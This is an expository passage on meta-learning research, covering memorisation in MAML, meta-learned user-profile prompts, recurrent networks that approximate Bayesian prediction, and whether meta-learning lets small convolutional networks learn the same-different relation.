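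The number of examples also matters. In experiments by Goldblum and colleagues, MetaOptNet beat ordinary training by 6.5 points on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks but lost by 1.5 points on 5-shot tasks from CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs. This would be expected if meta-learning helps mainly by making clusters tight, because an average of five examples is less sensitive to an unlucky choice of examples than a single example is.

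### How a meta-learner can ignore its support set

NIL learns nothing new about images from the support set, but its answers still depend on the labels there. A meta-learner can also ignore the support set entirely. If "cat" is label 1 and "dog" is label 2 in every training task, one fixed classifier can answer every query correctly without the support set, so a model that uses it gets no lower training loss. When a new task has different animals, the fixed classifier has not learned which labels go with them.

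The standard protection is to reshuffle the labels from task to task, so that the picture of a cat no longer determines the answer.

*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) calls this failure memorisation. A meta-learner that has memorised its training tasks can still classify new photographs of classes it was trained on, such as cats, but it fails on new classes. This differs from memorising random labels, where a network stores the answer for each image.

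Labels cannot always be reshuffled. In one of the study's experiments, the model had to report how far an object in a picture was turned from its reference position, and reshuffling the angles would have destroyed this task. The support set showed the same object at known angles, from which the model could work out the reference position. But there were only 50 training objects, so a network could memorize the reference position of each and ignore the support set.

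Yin and colleagues measured the effect in classification by giving each class one permanent label. The table shows MAML's accuracy on training tasks before it adapted to the support set and on new tasks after it adapted. Guessing would give an accuracy of 5% on Omniglot and 20% on miniImageNet. The remedy is a penalty explained below.

| Tasks with permanent labels | Method | Training tasks, before adaptation | New tasks, after adaptation |
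|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | MAML | 99.2% | 7.8% |
| | MAML with remedy | 5.0% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | MAML | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| | MAML with remedy | 5.0% | 94.1% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | MAML | 99.4% | 26.3% |
| | MAML with remedy | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot | MAML | 21.0% | 41.6% |
| | MAML with remedy | 20.2% | 53.8% |

In the 1-shot experiments, MAML classified almost every training query correctly without the support set, but did little better than guessing on new tasks. The 5-shot results are less clear. On Omniglot, accuracy before adaptation varied so much between runs that some networks had probably memorised the tasks and others had not. On miniImageNet, accuracy before adaptation was close to chance, so there was little memorisation to prevent. The remedy still raised accuracy on new tasks by 12 points, so it must also help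 in some other way.

Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, produced memorisation in the same way in MAML and in a network with memory. In MAML, they found that accuracy before adaptation rises during training instead of staying at chance level, which is a useful warning sign of memorisation.

### Making memorisation costly

The remedy by Yin and colleagues limits how much the network can store. A memorising network must keep the label of every training class in its weights, while a network that reads the support set doesn't need to. The researchers therefore penalise stored information:

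loss = query loss + β × KL

They replace each penalised weight with a random number from a bell curve whose mean μ and standard deviation σ the network learns. KL measures how far this curve is from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one weight, it is

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A weight with μ = 0 and σ = 1 is pure noise and stores nothing, so its penalty is 0. A weight with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 has a fairly precise value, and its penalty is ½ × (4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61) = 3.81. In MAML, the penalty applies only to layers that the inner loop does not adapt, so the network can still learn freely from the support set.

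The strength β has to suit the problem, because the network memorises if β is too low and can't store enough to do any task well if it is too high. With a good β, MAML's average squared error on the 15 new objects fell from 5.39 to 2.26, with angles scaled from 0 to 10. For a method that summarises the support set without changing any weights, the error fell from 8.48 to 2.89, whereas an ordinary penalty on large weights reduced it only to 6.86.

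In the same experiment, the networks that had memorised had lower training error than those that had learned to adapt. Choosing the network with the lowest training error would therefore favour one that had memorised, which is the wrong kind.

On miniImageNet, the improved MAML beat the simple method of labelling each query by its nearest neighbour by less than three percentage points. The simple method scored 41.1% on the 1-shot tasks and 51.0% on the 5-shot tasks.

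### Meta-learned prompts

A similar question applies to language models that adapt to a user through their prompt. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (Byrne, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) treated each user as a task and the user's past choices as the support set. A language model with fixed weights read these choices, wrote a short profile of the user, and used the profile to predict the user's next choice. Training could change only the shared instruction for writing profiles, which an automatic search repeatedly rewrote to improve predictions for a group of training users.

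The table gives results for 200 new users on two tasks: predicting which of 15 categories the user would choose for a news article, and predicting the user's rating of a product from 1 to 5.

| Method | Correct categories | Average error in rating |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Profile of a random other user | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| Profile, original instruction | 77.5% | 0.400 |
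| Profile, meta-learned instruction | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| Profile, instruction learned from mismatched histories | 74.0% | 0.425 |
| 20 relevant past choices, no profile | 79.0% | 0.250 |

The meta-learned instruction was no better than the handwritten one it started from. It was also not significantly better than an instruction learned from mismatched histories, where the researchers built each training user's profile from someone else's past choices.

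Byrne and colleagues explain this with a further test on 30 users. When they replaced each user's history with another user's, the score that the search was maximising fell only from 0.833 to 0.800 for categories and from 0.896 to 0.883 for ratings. Neither difference was significant. They conclude that the score does not reflect whether a profile belongs to the right user, so no search could learn adaptation from it.

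That conclusion is too strong for 30 users. The 95% interval for the categories includes a benefit of up to 0.117 from the right history. Among the 200 new users, results were 74.0–77.5% with the right user's profile and 66.5% with a random user's, so the right history clearly helps. More likely, the handwritten instruction already extracted most of what a short profile can hold, and the search had too few users to find small improvements. The experiment also covers only one language model and two tasks.

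### Changing the labels

A simple test can show whether a trained meta-learner uses its support labels:

1. Choose a task and record the model's answers to the queries.
2. Keep all the images, but move every label to the next class, so that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3 and, in a 5-way task, 5 becomes 1.
3. Give the model the relabelled support set and the same queries.
4. Count how many answers moved in the same way as the labels.

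Swapping the labels in the support set tests whether a model uses them. If the model gives a picture of a cat label 1 before the swap and label 2 after it, its answer followed the support set, whereas a model that has memorised "cat" as label 1 gives the same answer both times. The test should include training tasks, because a memorising model appears to do well on them. Unlike the attacks on support images, this test changes only the labels, so a changed answer must come from them.

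The result doesn't show whether the features changed. Every answer from a prototypical network or NIL will follow the labels, because both methods use labels only to name groups of features. A researcher would still need to freeze the body and measure the loss of accuracy to find out whether the body has learned anything from the task.

A MAML network that has memorised its training tasks can also pass the test. With the usual labels, it already classifies the support images correctly, so its loss is close to zero and the inner loop changes almost nothing. With the shifted labels, every support image counts as misclassified, so the loss is large and a few steps of gradient descent may be enough to make the network's answers follow the new labels. Accuracy on training tasks before any adaptation is therefore the more reliable check for MAML.

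## What procedure does a meta-trained network with memory carry out?

MAML adapts to a new task by changing its weights, but a recurrent network can adapt with its weights fixed, because its output depends on an internal state that it carries from one step to the next. The maze-solving agent has no memory, so it cannot do this. In theory, training a recurrent network on many tasks should make it approximate Bayesian inference, the optimal way to combine prior expectations with evidence. Researchers have tested this mainly on small problems with coins, slot machines and puzzles, because they can calculate the best possible answers and compare the network's answers with them.

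### Learning with fixed weights

At step t, the network receives an input xₜ and combines it with its previous state sₜ₋₁ to compute an output yₜ and a new state sₜ:

yₜ = f(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)

sₜ = g(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)

Training determines the functions f and g, which then stay fixed. Suppose the network has to predict the flips of a coin with an unknown bias. Its state could be the number of heads and the number of tails so far. After each flip, g adds 1 to the matching count, and f turns the counts into a prediction. After 20 flips, the prediction is adapted to this coin, even though f and g haven't changed.

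The network learns to keep the counts through training. In each training episode, the training program resets the network's state, picks a task at random (here, a new coin), generates a sequence and adjusts the weights to reduce the network's loss over that sequence. The loss for one flip is −ln q, where q is the probability the network assigned to the actual outcome.

### Why a low average loss requires Bayesian prediction

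Suppose each episode's coin has a chance θ of heads, and that training draws θ uniformly between 0 and 1. The network has seen three heads and one tail. A coin with chance θ produces these four flips, in a given order, with probability θ³(1 − θ). The average of this over all coins is 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20. For the same four flips followed by another head, the average is 1/5 − 1/6 = 1/30. So among all training episodes that start with these four flips, the fifth flip is heads in a share of

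(1/30) / (1/20) = 4/6

The network cannot distinguish these episodes, so it must give the same prediction q in all of them. Its average loss, −(4/6) ln q − (2/6) ln(1 − q), has a minimum of 0.637 at q = 4/6. Predicting the observed frequency, 3/4, would give 0.654. The difference of 0.017 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions, which is zero only when they are equal.

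Bayes' rule also gives 4/6. It weights every possible coin by how probable that coin makes the observed flips, then averages the coins' probabilities of heads. With a uniform prior, the result is always (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). The order of the flips doesn't matter, so the network only needs to store the number of heads and the number of flips. For 20 flips, this reduces 1,048,576 possible sequences to 21 possible pairs of counts.

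Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, state the general result. If ξ is the probability of a sequence averaged over all training tasks, and π is the probability that the network gives it, then

average loss of π − average loss of ξ = KL(ξ‖π) ≥ 0

The network is Bayes-optimal when this difference is zero, meaning no predictor can do better on average without being told the task. The argument assumes that the network can represent the optimal predictions and that training finds them. It applies only to tasks drawn from the same distribution as in training, and it does not specify how the network computes its predictions.

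### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. In a bandit task, the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payouts, so it must balance trying both against using the one that seems better.

| Task | Versions | What the optimal solution has to remember |
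|---|---|---|
| Predict a coin flip | 3 | Two counts |
| Predict one of three outcomes | 3 | Three counts |
| Predict a number drawn from a bell curve | 2 | An estimate of the mean and its precision |
| Predict a number drawn from an exponential distribution | 2 | The number of observations and their sum |
| Choose between levers that pay 0 or 1 | 2 | Successes and failures for each lever |
| Choose between levers with bell-curve payouts | 2 | An estimate and its precision for each lever |

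The versions mostly differ in the prior. For example, one draws the coin's bias uniformly and another makes low chances of heads more common. Every episode lasted 20 steps. The networks used an LSTM, a type of recurrent layer, with a state of 64 numbers for prediction and 512 for bandits. The researchers trained ten networks for each task.

In prediction tasks, each network and the optimal predictor were given the same observations. The KL divergences between their predictions were summed over the 20 steps of each episode and averaged over 500 episodes. In bandit tasks, several strategies can be optimal, so rewards were compared instead. By these measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal solutions. In the published examples, the networks continued to match the optimal solutions for ten steps beyond the length of the training episodes.

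Mikulik and colleagues also followed the networks through training. The ten networks for a task behaved somewhat differently at first, then all converged on the optimal behaviour. They learned different parts of the task at different times rather than improving evenly across the 20 steps of an episode. Networks without recurrence, which received only a short window of recent steps, did much worse, as expected if the task requires remembering the whole episode.

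### Translating one system's states into the other's

Two systems can give the same outputs and work differently inside. Mikulik and colleagues therefore adapted a test from computer science called simulation. One machine simulates another if there is a consistent way to translate each state of the second into a state of the first, so that both then produce the same outputs and move on to matching states. The researchers tested this approximately:

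1. Give both systems the same inputs and record their states.
2. Reduce the network's state to its two to four main directions of variation, as many as the optimal solution has numbers to remember. After training, these captured 88% to 97% of the variation.
3. Train a small translator network to turn one system's states into the other's.
4. On 500 new episodes, measure how far the translated states are from the real ones (state dissimilarity).
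5. Put the translated states into the second system and compare its outputs with those of the first (output dissimilarity).

Translating the network's states into states of the optimal solution worked well by both measures. Translating in the other direction often produced noticeably different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks store more information than they need. For example, heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads give the same counts but may leave the network in two different states. A translator can turn both states into "two heads, one tail", but it cannot recover the right state from those counts. The method may add to the mismatch, because it sets everything outside the network's main directions to its average value.

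The successful direction is weaker evidence than it seems. If the translator recovers the correct counts, the optimal solution will produce the optimal output from them, so comparing that output with the network's own repeats the earlier comparison of behaviour. The new evidence is that the counts can be recovered from the network's state, but in the bandit tasks this was often just as true before training.

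Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect". An untrained recurrent network with a large state will usually end up in a different state after each different input sequence. Its state therefore records the whole history, and a flexible translator can work out the counts from it, much as a powerful decoder could identify objects from the retina. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that the problem is general. In its experiments, sufficiently complex translations could align networks almost perfectly with an algorithm even when the networks could not do the task.

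Genewein and colleagues provide some evidence that doesn't depend on a flexible translator. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on coins with uniformly distributed biases and plotted the two main directions of variation in each network's state. One corresponded to the number of flips so far and the other to the ratio of heads to tails, which together determine how many heads and how many tails have occurred.

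### Adding a prediction objective

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) tried to train agents whose states are closer to the optimal ones. A standard agent learns what to remember only from reward. In their version, the recurrent part learns by predicting the next observation and reward. It passes a compact summary through a narrow layer to a separate part that chooses actions. The standard agent had the same layers but no prediction objective.

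One of the tasks is the Tiger problem, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, opening the treasure's door gains 10, and listening loses 1 but is sometimes misleading. The agent only needs to remember the probability that the tiger is behind a given door. If listening is right 70% of the time and the agent has heard the tiger on the left twice, the probability that it is there is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84%. Opening the right-hand door would still lose about 7 points on average, so the agent should keep listening.

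On ordinary bandits and the easier Tiger problems, both agents earned close to the best possible reward. But when Kuo and colleagues applied the simulation test to the narrow layer, the predictive agent's states were closer to the optimal ones, especially when the test translated optimal states into the agent's. Near-optimal behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee a near-optimal summary of the past.

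In harder tasks, the difference also affected behaviour. In one bandit task, one of ten levers gave a reward of 5 and the rest gave 1. An eleventh lever gave a small reward whose size identified the best lever (0.3 meant lever 3). The standard agent learned to pull the eleventh lever first but did not use the information consistently, and only the predictive agent learned the optimal strategy.

The predictive agent also performed better when the task changed. Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on a Tiger problem in which the tiger moves and listening is 70% accurate, then tested them with listening 80% accurate. The predictive agent averaged −15.9 and the standard agent −25.6.

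Kuo and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to prediction. However, their agent also had a penalty that discourages storing unnecessary information, and removing this penalty made the states less like the optimal ones in most tasks. They did not report results for an agent with the penalty but without prediction, so it is unclear how much prediction and the penalty each contribute.

### Reward and knowledge of the state

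In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) separately measured an agent's reward and its knowledge of the task's state. The tasks are automata, simple machines that move between a few states as they read symbols. In the parity task, for example, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent chooses about half of the symbols and the rest are random. It sees every symbol but never the state, and it gets a reward only if the machine ends in an accepting state.

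Each network learned a single automaton, so this is not meta-learning, and the symbols determine the state exactly, leaving no uncertainty. But the experiment tests whether training on reward makes a network's memory keep track of what the task requires. Allchin compared the agent's reward with the best possible and used a linear probe to look for the state. Recurrent networks trained directly to output the state could do it, so the agents did not fail for lack of capacity.

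On 153 randomly generated automata, the results were:

| | Reward at least 85% of the best possible | Lower reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probe recovers the state | 26 | 21 |
| Probe does not recover the state | 2 | 104 |

The probe recovered the state in 26 of the 28 automata on which agents earned high reward. This fits the idea that near-optimal behaviour usually requires tracking the state. But low reward doesn't reveal the cause of the failure, since in 21 cases the agent's network contained the state and the agent still chose badly.

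The probe failed on 86 of the 103 automata in which no symbol ever merges two states, such as parity, compared with 20 of the other 50. This is probably because reward provides very little information for learning them. In parity, a single random symbol later in the sequence makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent did before, so the final reward gives almost no information about an early choice. With a simple training method, the parity agent still performed at the level of random play after five times as much training.

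Allchin's results also suggest that a prediction objective helps when the predicted signal carries information about the state. In one task, the network had to track a remainder after division by 5. Reward reached 93% of the best possible when the network received an extra signal that revealed the state on 10% of steps and was also trained to predict that signal. With the signal alone, reward reached 90%, but the network tracked the state less accurately. When the extra signal was pure noise, predicting it could teach the network nothing about the state.

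### A transformer that computes in advance

Transformers have no recurrent state, but they can use everything in their input as memory. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a small transformer on many mazes. For each new maze, the transformer received a record of another agent's exploration and a current location, and had to output the best next move. Once the record included a single visit to the reward, the transformer found its way almost perfectly in a five-by-five grid. In over 60% of tests it took shortcuts that were not in the record, compared with 2% when moves were chosen at random.

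This kind of skill has two standard explanations. The agent might learn a value for each location, based on the reward it can expect from there, and move towards higher values. Or it might plan a path by going through the steps between its location and the reward.

Fang and Rajan used linear decoders to look for values in the network. In mazes shaped like branching trees, the decoders could read values only within two or three steps of the reward, too close to guide the agent through the maze. In the grid, the decoders could read values everywhere, but they read values based on straight-line distance better than values based on the available moves. This suggests the network represented the geometry of the grid.

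To test for path planning, researchers used integrated gradients to find which parts of the record influenced the network's decision. These were mostly steps near the current location and near the reward. The network still chose correctly when it was prevented from retrieving the steps between them at the time of the decision.

The proposed explanation is that the network computes much of what it needs before it has to decide, and stores the results alongside the recorded steps. In the grid, it works out positions and then the direction of the reward. In the tree, it marks the steps on the path between the root and the reward. If the current location is on a marked step, it follows the path to the reward. Otherwise, it moves towards the root. This rule works because only 6 of the 127 locations require moving away from the root.

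The tree strategy could still count as a kind of planning, since the network seems to link steps backwards from the reward, but before the stage that the test examined. The evidence rules out that the network retrieves the whole path when it makes a decision. The detailed analysis covers only the best of five trained networks. Still, earlier researchers had inferred planning from the behaviour of similar agents, and this network shows that such behaviour can have another cause.

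### In what sense are these networks Bayesian?

Matching outputs are good evidence that a network approximates the optimal predictions on tasks like those in training. Comparing only single predictions gives weaker evidence about the network's prior. Suppose that all coins are fair in one world, while in a second world half have two heads and half have two tails. The right probability of heads on the first flip is 50% in both. After one head, it is still 50% in the first world but 100% in the second. Mikulik and colleagues compared predictions at all 20 steps, so a network with the wrong prior in this example would have failed their test at the second flip.

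Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recovered the whole prior from outputs using predictive Monte Carlo, an existing statistical technique. They were the first to apply it to transformers of this kind. They let a trained transformer continue a sequence of flips by sampling from its own predictions, then recorded the share of heads in the completed sequence. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of possible biases. Starting with no flips gives the network's implicit prior, and starting with observed flips gives its updated estimate. For a transformer trained on uniformly distributed biases, both were close to the exact Bayesian answers. Their argument that comparing predictions cannot establish this applies to comparing them one step at a time, since predictive Monte Carlo also uses only predictions.

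Matching states would also show that the network keeps the same summary of the past as the optimal solution. The evidence for this is mixed, because the LSTMs seem to store unnecessary details and the networks of Kuo and colleagues could behave almost optimally with quite different states. "Bayesian" therefore describes what these networks compute better than how they compute it. Their outputs can also be described in other terms, since *Learning to Infer* (2026) analyses similar networks as ordinary statistical estimators, with the true parameter fixed but unknown.

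The network's prior also need not match its training tasks exactly. If training uses only ten coins, the optimal predictor considers only those ten biases. Aswadi and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which transformers behaved roughly this way when trained on few tasks. When trained on more tasks, they behaved as if new tasks could come from the whole range, which was not optimal for the tasks they had trained on but helps on new ones.

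On more complex problems, training may not reach the optimum. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports that a standard recurrent agent was Bayes-optimal on simple bandits but did very poorly on simulated walking and robot tasks, where it soon stopped improving.

When the test tasks differ from the training tasks, even a perfectly trained network can be wrong, because it applies the prior from training. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) trained transformers on problems that came with a description of the answer, which was relevant 90% of the time. The networks gave the descriptions a weight of about 0.88, and still did so in tests where every description was relevant. A Bayesian with the same experience would do the same, since a description on its own doesn't indicate that descriptions have become more reliable.

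The coin example shows the same problem. Suppose each coin in the test is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. After three heads and one tail, the 80% coin is 16 times as likely as the other, so the right prediction for the next toss is a 76% chance of heads. A network trained on uniformly distributed biases would still predict 67%.

Genewein and colleagues tried to adapt such networks to these two coins by searching for the best input to show them first, without changing the weights. No input made them optimal. With a uniform prior, any sequence of flips leads to a distribution with at most one peak, while this task needs one peak at 20% and another at 80%. Artificial inputs that do not correspond to any flips helped, but not enough. Retraining all the weights on the new coins made the networks optimal.

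## Can meta-learning change what a convolutional network generalises?

A network may fail a behavioural test because of its architecture or its training. ResNet-50's preference for texture over shape, for example, reversed after training on stylised images. Convolutional networks' difficulty with the same-different relation, judging whether two shapes are identical, looked more permanent. They repeatedly failed to apply the relation to unfamiliar kinds of shape, and some researchers concluded that they could not learn it. In 2025, small convolutional networks trained with MAML succeeded on most of the shapes that earlier networks had failed on.

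### Why memorising shapes is not enough

In the standard task, an image contains two black outlines on a white background. The right answer is "same" if the outlines differ only in position, and "different" otherwise. The test uses new shapes, so remembering the training shapes doesn't help. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* contrasts this with ordinary classification, where the answer depends on one object's features rather than on how two objects' features compare.

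In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) trained nine small networks on the 23 visual puzzles in the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test. The networks did worse on puzzles about sameness than on puzzles about position, such as whether the largest of three shapes is in the middle. On one puzzle about mirror images, even the best network was not significantly better than chance after a million examples. People needed about six examples, though they also had a lifetime of visual experience.

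Because the puzzles differ in appearance, the researchers also used one set of images for two tasks. Each image contained small square patterns of black and white pixels. Networks quickly learned to classify the patterns' arrangement as horizontal or vertical. Learning to classify two patterns as identical or different was harder. The difficulty increased with image size, but larger patterns made little difference. In images more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the training runs never did better than chance, even with 20 million training images.

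This suggests the networks were not memorising patterns. Enlarging a pattern from 3×3 to 7×7 pixels raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to over 500 trillion, which should have made memorising much harder. Ricci and colleagues propose that the networks learned "subtraction templates", filters with opposite weights in two regions, so that identical patterns cancel out. For patterns of two pixels, the weights could be 1 and 2 in one region and −1 and −2 in the other. Two copies of (1, 0) then give 1 − 1 = 0, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 1 − 2 = −1.

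Such a template works for any pattern, but only if the two patterns are one particular distance and direction apart. Two patterns 4 pixels wide have about 6,400 possible relative positions in an image 60 pixels wide, and about 62,000 in one 180 pixels wide. A network that needs a separate template for each relative position has not learned a general rule.

### From new shapes to new kinds of shape

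Larger networks soon did better. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. With 28,000 training images, it reached high accuracy on all 23 puzzles. But the test shapes came from the same generator as the training shapes.

Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, therefore created nine new families of shapes. Seven consist of polygons: irregular, regular, unclosed, drawn with thicker lines, randomly coloured, filled in, or "scrambled". In the scrambled family, a "different" pair is a polygon and a cut-up version of it. The other two families are arrows and angular lines.

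A ResNet-50 trained on the original outlines had an AUC above 0.9 on new outlines, but below 0.7 on coloured shapes, filled shapes, lines and arrows (guessing gives 0.5). Training on nine of the ten families improved results on the tenth, but they were still poor when the tenth was lines. In another test, the researchers trained networks on all ten families, then added a horizontal stroke to the line shapes, which turned each into a pair of connected squares. The networks often judged two of these new shapes to be the same when they were different.

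Puebla and Bowers concluded that the relation was beyond current convolutional networks. Nautilus quotes Puebla as saying it was "very unlikely" that such networks would solve the problem by themselves. Funke advised caution about claiming that the networks cannot learn it.

### The same networks after meta-learning

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) changed the training method instead of the architecture. Their networks had two, four or six convolutional layers and were modelled on the small networks that had failed in 2018. They used the ten families of shapes from 2022.

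Each family served as a task for MAML. An episode contained images from only one family, with 4, 6, 8 or 10 labelled support images, half of them "same", and three query images. There were 1,000 episodes per family, or roughly 100,000 images in total. For comparison, the researchers trained the same architectures conventionally on the same images, pooling the support and query images. Chance accuracy is 50%.

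| Test | Conventional training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the training families, two layers | About 50% on most families | About 50% on most families |
| New images from the training families, six layers | About 50% | Almost 100% |
| A family left out of training, six layers | Not reported | About 95% on most families, lower on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes |

Depth mattered as well as training, since the two-layer network mostly failed with either method, though oddly it reached 99% on scrambled shapes and 80% on lines when trained conventionally. Gupta and colleagues compared their six-layer network with Puebla and Bowers's much larger ResNets on families left out of training. The six-layer network did better on all three of its weakest families, and it was consistently better than chance even on lines, the hardest.

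### How fair is the comparison?

The meta-learned network had an advantage over the ResNets because it took a gradient step on 4 to 10 labelled images of the new family before making its predictions, while the ResNets received no labelled examples of that family. The scores also measure different things, since accuracy depends on the threshold a network uses to separate "same" from "different" and AUC does not. A few labelled examples could help a network adjust that threshold.

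So few examples can hardly teach the relation from scratch, since about 10,000 images per family were not enough with conventional training. The network's ability to recognise sameness must therefore come mostly from its starting weights, much as MAML mostly reuses features on photographs. Those weights might even be enough by themselves, because "same" has the same label in every family. The network could then classify images without using the support set, as meta-learners that memorise their training tasks do. Here, though, the rule it applies to every family could be the relation that the researchers want it to learn.

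Gupta and colleagues describe meta-learning here more as a training algorithm than as a way to find starting weights. Accuracy before the gradient step would show whether the network needs the support set, but their conference paper does not report it.

The conventional baseline is also too weak to test generalisation. It performed at chance on new images from its own training families, so it had not learned a rule that it could apply to another family. The researchers trained it with one learning rate, ten times MAML's outer-loop rate, and other settings might have worked better. The experiment therefore shows that MAML found a solution where one conventional training setup did not. Testing whether meta-learning improves generalisation would require a conventionally trained network that does well on the training families and then receives the same support images and gradient step as the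 MAML network.

Most of the families left out of training also closely resembled families in it. The thick-lined shapes, for example, are irregular polygons with lines two pixels wide instead of one. Arrows and lines, which don't closely resemble any other family, were among the three weakest families. The results of about 95% may therefore mostly reflect generalisation to similar shapes. The connected squares and the three other extra families that Puebla and Bowers designed would be a harder test.

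### Conventional training can also work

Training without meta-learning can also help. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found that a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on random outlines stayed at chance. They then took a ResNet-50 already trained with captions (CLIP) and fine-tuned it conventionally on one of four kinds of object, with no labelled examples of the other three.

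| Objects used for fine-tuning | Accuracy on new objects of the same kind | Average accuracy on the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Random outlines | 97.7% | 83.9% |
| Handwritten characters | 97.4% | 88.9% |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 98.1% | 76.7% |
| Photographs of objects | 97.3% | 67.6% |

The four networks were almost equally accurate on familiar kinds of object but differed by up to 21 points on unfamiliar ones. The network fine-tuned on photographs was 50.1% accurate on random outlines, no better than guessing. This is probably because a network can compare photographs by colour or texture, but outlines only by shape. The results are medians of five runs, and two of the five runs with fine-tuning on characters generalised much less well than the other three.

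Architecture also affects generalisation. A vision transformer with the same kind of pretraining, fine-tuned on random outlines, averaged 97.8% on the other kinds of object, compared with 83.9% for the ResNet-50. *Mind the GAP* (2024) describes a model that processes an image through a series of glimpses. It performed consistently on 13 unfamiliar families of shapes, with slightly lower accuracy on only two.

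### Can starting weights replace a suitable architecture?

Gupta and colleagues varied the training but studied only convolutional networks. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked whether meta-learning can give different architectures the same inductive bias. They meta-trained 430 models of four types: fully connected networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. For each type, they tried 16 combinations of depth and width and continued training the one that did best on validation tasks.

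The method, Meta-SGD, extends MAML by learning the starting weights and also how far and in which direction to move each one. Each meta-learned network took one step on a new task. For comparison, the same architectures started from random weights and took up to 200 ordinary steps.

One task was to learn a concept, such as a combination of colour and size, from 10 labelled pictures. Another was to recognise Omniglot characters, with 20 classes and five examples of each. The table shows accuracy on new tasks. Randomly initialised networks were measured after 200 steps. For the last column, meta-training used only ancient alphabets.

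| Network | Concepts, random start | Concepts, meta-learned | Characters, random start | Characters, meta-learned | Characters, meta-learned on ancient alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 77.5% | 93.5% | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 84.2% | 93.7% | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 81.8% | 94.6% | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 80.7% | 94.3% | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

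On concepts, meta-learning reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst architectures from 6.7 percentage points to 1.1. Part of this reduction comes from accuracy approaching 100%, which leaves less room for differences. With 15 labelled pictures instead of 10, the worst architecture made about 25% more errors than the best, both with and without meta-learning.

The results on characters are more mixed. The gap between the three types other than the LSTM shrank from 62 points to 20, and a meta-learned transformer beat a randomly initialised convolutional network. But the LSTM still performed so poorly that the gap across all four types grew slightly, from 65 points to 69. Bencomo and colleagues' conclusion that architecture is a weak constraint therefore fits the concept task much better than this one.

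### Tasks far from meta-training

In the third task, modular arithmetic, a network had to predict the remainder when a number from 0 to 99 is divided by a hidden number, the modulus. If the modulus is 7, for example, the answer for 15 is 1. The support set contained noisy examples for one modulus.

Meta-training on odd moduli worked fairly well for the even ones between them. With 20 examples shown as images, the convolutional network's average squared error was 1.2, compared with 35.4 after ten training steps from a random start. But after meta-training on moduli from 1 to 20, the error on moduli from 21 to 40 was 65.6, higher than the 55.9 from a random start. Always predicting the average remainder for each of these larger moduli would give an error of roughly 80.

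All four types failed in this way. Their meta-learned versions took one step and did worse than networks that started from random weights and took ten, even when the support set covered every number from 0 to 99. In the published examples, an LSTM still produced curves like those for the smaller moduli it had trained on. More steps might have reduced the meta-learned networks' error, but the comparison shows that starting weights suited to one range of tasks can hurt performance outside it.

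When meta-training was limited to ancient alphabets, the convolutional network kept 95% of the accuracy it had reached with all the training alphabets, while the transformer kept 62%. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, which makes it less sensitive to where a stroke lies, whichever alphabets it trained on.

### What a failed test can establish

A failed behavioural test shows only what one trained network does. To claim that an architecture cannot learn something, researchers also need to vary the training data, starting weights, learning rate and training method. Repeated failures then make the claim more plausible but do not prove it, and one clear success refutes it. Gupta and colleagues' six-layer network learned to judge sameness across these ten families, which shows that such small networks can do so, but not that they can learn a rule for every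 kind of shape.

The same caution applies to explanations of why a model fails. Ricci and colleagues had suggested that recognising sameness depends on feedback mechanisms such as attention. Funke and colleagues replied that even if a model with attention succeeds where another fails, attention may not be necessary. Their ResNet-50 solved the puzzles without feedback.

However, a bias that appears under every ordinary training method still matters to people who use those methods. Suppose a factory uses a network to check whether two parts are identical. If the network fails on parts of a new design, the factory has a problem even if another training method might have prevented it. The remedy of Gupta and colleagues also requires someone to know in advance which relation matters and to produce labelled examples of it in many families.

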